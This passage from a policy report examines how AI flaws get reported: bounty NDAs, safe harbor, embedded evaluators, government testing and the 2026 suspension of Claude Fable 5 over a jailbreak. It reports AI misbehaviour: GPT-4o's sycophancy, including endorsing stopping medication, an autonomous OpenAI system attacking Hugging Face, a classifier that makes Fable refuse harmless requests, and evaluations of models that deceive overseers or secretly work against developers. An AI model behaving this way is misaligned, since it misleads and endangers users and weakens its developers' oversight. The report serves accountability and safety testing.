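The case for secrecy is strong while a jailbreak still works, because other people can use a published method for extracting weapons information before the developer responds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to how far the contracts extend. Anthropic's private bounty forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. The contracts also do not clearly allow a researcher who has reported a jailbreak to one company to warn others whose models it works on. Researchers cannot rely on the platform's ordinary rules either, because HackerOne's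 *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* let a program's own confidentiality terms take precedence.

Secrecy requirements can also deter people from joining the program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that reactions to OpenAI's bio bounty were largely critical on the forum Hacker News. Users there pointed out that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission. One user with relevant interests wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, wonders why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organization what is wrong with it, particularly when payment is uncertain. These comments come from people who chose to complain, so they are poor evidence of how many capable researchers stay away.

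Anthropic sets disclosure deadlines when it reports security flaws in other organizations' software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the normal window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest. The new limits apply to flaws it reports from January 2027. Researchers in Anthropic's private bounty, by contrast, may have to stay silent forever about what they find.

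Publishing a software flaw does customers little harm once they have installed the patch, but a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model. This is a reason to delay publication and to let researchers warn the other companies. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, made a related argument about the organizations that use Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws, saying that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026).

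Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The NDAs would also allow reports to governments and to other affected developers. This seems a reasonable compromise, because it keeps the dangerous details secret and still lets the public learn how often safeguards fail.

The secret rubrics are harder to defend. Developers advertise how well their models resist attack, so they have a motive to grade a successful jailbreak as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not prove that any developer has done this, but an outsider could not easily detect it because both the rubric and the findings are secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish enough of the rubric for an expert to apply it, and to let an independent expert hear appeals.

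### Anthropic's open program for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic already meets some of these demands for jailbreaks involving cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one that works on Claude Fable 5, without signing an NDA. Reporters may publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. This program is unpaid, whereas Anthropic's program for CBRN weapons jailbreaks offers payment but restricts what researchers can disclose.

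Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Anthropic set up the program after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, when the company badly needed to show that it could deal with jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic announced the program as the restrictions ended, which fits this explanation. The program's subject may also have made openness easier. Security professionals, and Anthropic itself, hold the long-standing view that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, but few people would say the same of instructions for making a pathogen.

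Anthropic has also published a draft severity scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
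- how easily an attacker could find it

The total gives a provisional level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to attackers' existing tools, grading stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been serious, but one that helps a model find it today is graded CJS-0 because every scanner already detects it.

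The reporter's standing affects only one part of the scale Anthropic uses to grade jailbreaks, the score for ease of discovery. A jailbreak scores zero there if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if "a trusted reporter" has kept it confidential. This makes sense as a measure of danger, since a jailbreak that a trusted person keeps secret is less likely to reach criminals. However, the same jailbreak could get a lower grade if a trusted researcher reports it than if a stranger does, which is the opposite of what one might expect from a system that favors insiders. Anthropic still does the grading, but a reporter who disagrees can at least point to the criteria.

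### Legal risk and safe harbor

A developer could sue people who probe its model without permission or close their accounts. Asking for harmful answers generally breaches the developer's usage policy, even if the purpose is to report them. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also makes some unauthorized access to computers a crime. It is doubtful that the act covers someone who only types prompts into their own account, but a student or hobbyist may not want to pay for legal advice on the question.

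A safe harbor is supposed to remove some of this risk. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research or disclosure if it decides, in its "sole determination", that the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow its policy. The researcher must avoid harming Anthropic's systems, take no more data than needed to prove the flaw, and make no threats. People on US sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions cannot meet the conditions, however careful their research.

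The protection is uncertain for reports about model behavior. Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models but also invites people to email jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that safe harbor may not clearly apply to findings that the security program excludes. Anthropic probably doesn't want to sue people for sending jailbreaks it invited, and it could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the policy. The safe harbor also covers only legal action by Anthropic. It does not mention account bans and cannot bind a prosecutor.

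An ordinary user who comes across a dangerous answer by accident risks little by reporting it. Trying to prove the flaw is riskier, because the repeated trials that make a report convincing can look just like misuse. Participants in a private bounty have the developer's permission to run such trials, so they can collect better evidence with less risk.

### AI-written reports

Bounties have always attracted some bad reports, and language models have made such reports almost effortless to write. The best-known bounty program harmed by them is that of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that bounties had helped the project find about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. It paid over $100,000 for them, or roughly $1,150 each, which is cheap for software so widely used.

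In January 2026 the curl project received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but after much work the team concluded that none was a vulnerability. Stenberg had already tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account. He ended the rewards to "remove the incentive for people to submit crap", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026). The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which proved a mistake. *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to HackerOne from March 1, still without payment for reports.

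Google had the same trouble on a larger scale. Its bounty for open-source software received a surge of AI-written reports, some describing imaginary ways to trigger a flaw and others pointing to real mistakes in code that never runs. In March, Google began demanding stronger proof for some reports and dropped some of the lower rewards (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On October 1 it stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through the program, explaining that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Google directs researchers to its other reward programs and has promised an update in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

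Both cases concern conventional software, where a reviewer can often check a report by running the code. Reports of strange model behavior are probably harder to verify, because a real flaw may appear only occasionally and someone can use an AI to fabricate a plausible transcript in seconds. A developer that offered a bounty for any disturbing answer could expect a very large number of submissions.

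Developers have mostly responded by asking for more proof, which in principle treats everyone alike. Anthropic reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI and requires reporters to validate their findings. When Anthropic is the one reporting many flaws to a software project, it first tries to agree with the maintainers on a pace they can sustain.

There is less evidence that the flood of reports has made public bounties favor known reporters. Their published rules reward the first valid report, whoever sent it. Track record does count for admission to private bounties, but Anthropic was already running one by invitation in 2024, well before curl stopped paying rewards. If proof requirements stop working, reputation is an obvious next filter, and it would disadvantage anyone reporting their first flaw.

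### Who earns the money

Most reporters can expect much less than the advertised maximums. OpenAI's security bounty opened in 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000, and Fortune (2023) found an average of $1,287.50 across the first 14 vulnerabilities. By spring 2026, the average over the previous three months was $590.95, according to DIGIT. The new safety bounty had made two awards in its first few days, averaging $500.

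Average payouts among winners leave out everyone who earned nothing. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a contest in which 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with a protected version of Claude, and four teams shared $55,000. Split evenly among all participants, the prize money would have come to about $162 each, for an average of nearly 900 interactions. The rules produced much of the inequality in payouts, because the two main prizes went to the first participant to pass all eight levels and the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

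HackerOne's figures do not separate newcomers from experienced researchers, and neither do the bounty pages of OpenAI and Anthropic. Newcomers are at a disadvantage because they may spend weeks on a flaw that someone else reports a day before they do, and they have no earlier findings to list when applying to a private program. A valid report to a public bounty would give them one, but only if they found a security flaw rather than strange model behavior.

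## Trusted testers, large customers and embedded evaluators

Bounty hunters usually test products that are already public. AI companies give some outsiders access to a model before release, when staff can still change it or hold it back, and show a few of them internal records that customers never see. These outsiders include specialist nonprofits, individual experts, large customers and, under separate agreements, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute.

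### Testing before release

Outside laboratories tested whether GPT-5 could help plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it would deceive the people overseeing it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), they received *checkpoints*, which are versions of a model saved during its development, and selected internal results. Testers in biology and cybersecurity also got versions without safeguards. Some testers could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can show that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

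Few organizations get this kind of access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three private evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the versions it was preparing to launch.

Individual experts can take part too. OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a model that never refuses a request, and to score how much it would help an expert compared with a novice. In 2023, OpenAI opened its Red Teaming Network to applicants from fields as varied as child safety and linguistics, and did not require AI experience. Members signed NDAs and were to be paid per project, and some might work only five or ten hours a year. Although the network admitted more kinds of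 people than a security bounty attracts, OpenAI still selected its members.

Accepted testers can also get a substantive reply, which Allan Brooks did not get to his three messages to OpenAI. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, the company retrained them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It then asked outside assessors to review its method. OpenAI changed the method after several weeks of discussion, published the recommendations it had adopted and gave its reasons for rejecting others.

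Testers give up some freedom in return. The contracts OpenAI published in 2025 required them to get its written approval before publishing and to keep anything they learned from an unreleased model confidential. One contract made an exception for noncommercial research on the publicly available version. It also ended most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets, which is less restrictive than the indefinite silence some private bounties require.

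Even for testers with standing and contacts, reporting a flaw does not guarantee a fix. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, has found this in its disputes with developers over severity and timing. Some disagreement about severity is reasonable, since a tester who has spent weeks on a flaw may overrate it. But the developer makes the decision, and it has a motive to underrate the flaw when it has a launch date to meet.

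### Large customers

Most large customers do not set out to find flaws, but they use models heavily and can take their business elsewhere. They can also buy faster support. Google Cloud, which sells access to Gemini, has advertised a Premium Support plan with a first response within 15 minutes for the most critical cases, in which a service has become unusable. A model that gives strange answers is still running, so a customer may have trouble getting a complaint about it treated as critical.

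A large customer can be more useful when it collects other people's reports. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that gathers reports from health workers about an AI scribe, a tool that writes up appointments. The reports combine the workers' comments with the scribe's text and their corrections to it. The hospital might notice that the scribe often makes mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. It can then warn its clinicians and report the pattern to the developer, with a much stronger case than a single nurse with one wrong note would have.

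Early access can work the same way. In 2023, OpenAI let Be My Eyes, a company that helps blind people with visual tasks, try its technology for interpreting images before adding it to ChatGPT. Be My Eyes began with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers and had 16,000 by September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the testers reported basic errors that the model stated with confidence, including a menu item that did not exist. The errors became rarer and less severe during the trial, but Be My Eyes still warned people not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions or cross the street.

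Most of these testers presumably had no influence at OpenAI. Their reports got through because a company they already used had a channel. But customers will not pass on every report. A hospital wants accurate notes, but an employer that screens job applicants with AI has much less reason to tell the developer that rejected applicants think the system is unfair.

### Evaluators inside the companies

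Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A model's risk also depends on how well the company monitors it, which evaluators cannot learn by testing the model alone.

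After details of the attack came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic had made a similar commitment and acted on it first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. So it wants evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does, and to share their evidence and conclusions.

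METR's team of six has Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to terms quoted in a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on alignment. The company compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

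OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the details of their assignments:

- Apollo Research is checking whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It can study checkpoints and monitoring records from that run.
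- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire is analyzing what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are best documented.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
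|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, on roughly the same level as Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts of earlier runs |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages it | Free only with people OpenAI has approved | OpenAI provides a point of contact |
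| Company's control over reports | Redactions within narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information, limits on using what employees say | Redactions of non-public information, no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the group's access "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell researchers what they are missing.

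Apollo is also dissatisfied. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, Apollo may be unable to answer the question it came to study. OpenAI told NPR that the field has no standards for this kind of work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has agreed to discuss a follow-up with broader access with Transluce for early 2027.

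Even limited access of this kind includes a way to appeal, which no open channel seems to offer. Transluce can escalate disagreements about access or redactions from its contact to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee.

The evaluators mostly look for different faults from those Brooks found. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, which ordinary users never see. Some faults could appear in both settings, since a chatbot that manipulates people might do so in an internal test and with a user at home. Transluce says in its disclosure policy that most of the issues it studies are behavioral flaws, including ones that affect users' wellbeing. Public bounties generally reject reports of such flaws. But a six-week review of selected tests is unlikely to reveal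 what happens to a lonely user after a month of conversation.

### Publication, redaction and delay

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports under the new arrangement. Сизов quotes the company as saying it can require redactions in predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

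METR soon had to use its right to describe redactions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

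Anthropic had removed nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although at that time it could veto the whole publication. The difference is probably because the earlier review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the later assessment drew on extensive private data. Deeper access gives evaluators a better basis for their conclusions, but the public may have to take more of those conclusions on trust.

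Despite the redactions, METR disagreed with part of Anthropic's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but says they may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An ordinary user could hardly have raised this objection, because the evidence for it was inside the company.

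OpenAI's terms are more restrictive because they let it request delays to publication as well as redactions of confidential information. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix findings before assessors published them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but if the finding is that a model deceives its users, they may keep relying on it during the delay.

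Apollo says OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo is also allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, in keeping with what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" rights. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could be a more serious limit for Transluce, since it will study at least one such model. Transluce will give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so they will at least reach people with authority over OpenAI.

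### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can alert evaluators to problems missing from company records, but only if they feel safe doing so. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said its investigation had found that the researchers had broken policies on handling sensitive information.

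The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

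Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because that depends on what the researchers shared and what permission they had. A company can welcome evaluators and still have good reasons to punish a leak. But employees who saw three colleagues fired may well tell an evaluator less, whatever the true reason.

The rules for OpenAI's embedded evaluators, announced five weeks later, could make this worse. NPR reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal publicly.

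OpenAI points out that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. These rules also help approved employees, who know that they may talk. The rules are least suited to an employee with a concern that management does not want to hear, who would have to notify the company before explaining it.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Developers can also give ordinary users' clicks more weight than the objections of people with privileged access. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, a few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

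Part of the cause was a training signal OpenAI had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, and OpenAI came to believe that its combined changes had weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare how users respond to the new and old versions, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI also had internal experts talk to the model, a step it informally calls a "vibe check". Some said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's release tests measured.

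The company had to choose between favorable numbers and the impressions of a few experts, and it relied on the numbers. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and later called this the wrong decision.

Complaints spread quickly online. Dai and colleagues report that users saw ChatGPT endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. Some noticed that it had got worse at quantitative work, while others provoked absurd answers and posted them. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began withdrawing the update the next day.

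The experts had high status because they worked for OpenAI and it had asked for their opinion. But their report that the model "feels slightly off" didn't identify a flaw, so it was hard to act on, like the complaint that "Claude seems worse today". OpenAI also had no measurement to back it up. The experts would probably have had a better chance of delaying the release if they had described a specific failure, such as the model praising a decision to stop taking medication.

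An A/B test can easily miss such a failure because it averages over everyone. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania. If it had tried the update on 100,000 people with the same share, that would be 70 people. Even if all 70 switched from liking ChatGPT's answers to disliking them, overall approval would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, and a slight improvement for everyone else would hide the drop. Some of the 70 might even have preferred the new version because it agreed with their delusions.

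Ordinary users therefore helped to produce and approve the update through their ratings, then got it withdrawn by complaining publicly. Users explained in their complaints what was wrong, which they could not do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sycophancy was also the kind of fault that Dai and colleagues expect social media to catch.

OpenAI promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when its test metrics look good. It also planned an optional early phase in which some users could try a model and comment before its release. This would give a few volunteers a say at the stage when OpenAI had overruled its own experts, although people who sign up to test unfinished software are probably more confident with technology than most ChatGPT users. Withdrawing the update did not end the underlying problem, and Allan Brooks's delusion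 began the following month.

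## Government early-access agreements

OpenAI's experts could only advise the company about GPT-4o, and it overruled them. Government testers cannot decide whether a model launches either, because their agreements with developers are voluntary. But the governments they work for can restrict a product by law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that took Anthropic's newest models offline three days after their release.

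### What the agreements provide

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI, announced the first two agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that sets out how the institute gets access to their major new models. According to a summary by the standards organization ANSI (2024), the memoranda cover access before and after release, as well as joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The memoranda are not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so a developer could presumably stop sharing its models without breaking any law.

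In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

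Developers frequently give CAISI a model with its safeguards reduced or removed for these evaluations. If a model refuses every question about explosives, testers learn little about the information it can produce, and the refusals offer no protection once someone finds a jailbreak. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

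The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It was still called CAISI during the events of 2025 and June 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute, which dates from the first AI safety summit in 2023, has similar voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it does this work to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems. Both companies have given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

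This access depended partly on the US government, so a reporter's country can evidently matter even when the reporter is a government laboratory. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share models with the institute before release. It dropped that request in October, according to a Telegraph story summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

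### From a government test to a fix

OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with US CAISI and UK AISI in September 2025. The clearest example is ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built. The team later attacked the released version and found two security vulnerabilities.

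At first CAISI thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. After further analysis, it built a demonstration that got past those protections about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

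The further analysis probably greatly affected how OpenAI received the report. Someone who stopped at the first stage would have had only a theoretical weakness to report, and bounty programs often close such reports. CAISI had the expertise and early access to turn the weakness into a working attack. The attack succeeded about half the time, which would be borderline under the rules of OpenAI's later Safety Bug Bounty.

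The British institute worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. The two teams met roughly weekly. OpenAI triaged more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the institute and responded by changing its products, correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers, which are automated filters for dangerous content. OpenAI also turned off its account-banning system during the institute's tests, a protection that an outsider running the same tests would not have had.

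Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its own classifiers. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes daily contact during critical phases and says the testers could see the classifiers' scores directly. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of vulnerability. When it published the account, it was still using a more recent universal jailbreak to make improvements.

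OpenAI's figure of one business day is the only repair time in these accounts. OpenAI gives none for the British reports, and Anthropic gives none at all. NIST's summary, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), directs readers to the companies' posts and adds no dates, so OpenAI is the only source for the figure, though NIST would probably not have recommended a post that it considered wrong. OpenAI also chose which example to publish, and companies tend to publish their better ones.

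The ordinary users who complained about Claude's answers that summer waited several weeks for a resolution. Much of the difference in speed must come from the quality of the reports, since CAISI had a working demonstration and the users had only a vague impression. But CAISI's report was so good partly because OpenAI helped.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone. Anthropic released Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organizations.

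The US government, the UK institute and others spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also told the government the release date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

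That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

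A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who lived in the United States or worked at Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all customers. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent Fable a message every minute and losing access at 9:59 p.m.

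Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names the Amazon report as the source of the government's concern and says the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique in that report. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had alarmed more senior officials, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

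### Where the accounts conflict

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's side in a post on X on June 13. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) and *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) both contrast his post with Anthropic's account.

| Question | Anthropic and people close to it | Sacks and other officials |
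|---|---|---|
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | 90 minutes, with no earlier word of a national security threat | Officials spent hours asking the company to cooperate |
| Did it refuse to act? | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow | Amodei refused either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model |
| How serious was the bypass? | Minor, because other public models could do the same things | Serious, because it opened up the abilities of a cyberweapon |
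| What was the evidence? | The government gave only verbal evidence, and its letter contained no specifics | A highly credible partner, trusted by both sides, had found the bypass |

The first disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because several hours of calls and a 90-minute deadline could both have happened on the same Friday. Anthropic also knew about the bypass from Amazon, so it is claiming only that it wasn't told the government regarded the bypass as a threat.

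It is harder to establish whether Amodei refused. A company that believes a finding is harmless might well decline to take down its main product, and officials could fairly call that a refusal. Anthropic did not address the charge in its June 30 post. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

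The evidence on severity favors Anthropic. The company tested whether eight other models could produce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, and all of them could, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Security expert Katie Moussouris read the report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what was in it. She also signed an open letter asking the commerce secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. Anthropic gave her the report, but she has also criticized the secrecy that AI companies impose on researchers and does not seem inclined to do them favors.

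The government may have had other information. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

### How much Amazon's status mattered

Fable went offline about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Allan Brooks and Barton-Cooper could not get a proper answer from OpenAI and xAI, although Barton-Cooper was reporting a universal jailbreak, a more serious type of finding than Amazon's. It seems very unlikely that either could have had a model withdrawn by the end of the week.

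Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but Anthropic knew about the finding and kept Fable online. Jassy's advantage was access to officials who could force Anthropic to act. He reached them through a chance remark to the White House, not through the early-access agreements, even though CAISI had the technical staff to judge the finding.

Officials were also receptive to Jassy's warning. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by adding about 50 organizations to the list of Mythos users the government had approved, and it was suing over a separate dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denies that this dispute played any part. Still, Jassy had warned about every leading company's models, and the government restricted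 only Anthropic's. An official told Axios that the others were not as capable.

The episode shows that a powerful reporter can get a model withdrawn within days when the government already distrusts the developer. It is much less clear whether the same call would have worked against a company in better standing.

### Whether the government overreacted

Ordinary users' reports often fail because nobody investigates them. A similar lack of investigation may have let Amazon's report succeed too quickly. Anthropic, Axios, and Herrera and Nolan describe phone calls, a deadline and a letter, but no attempt by CAISI to reproduce the finding and compare Fable with other models before the directive went out. These checks would not have taken long, since Anthropic could already write on June 12 that other public models found the same vulnerabilities.

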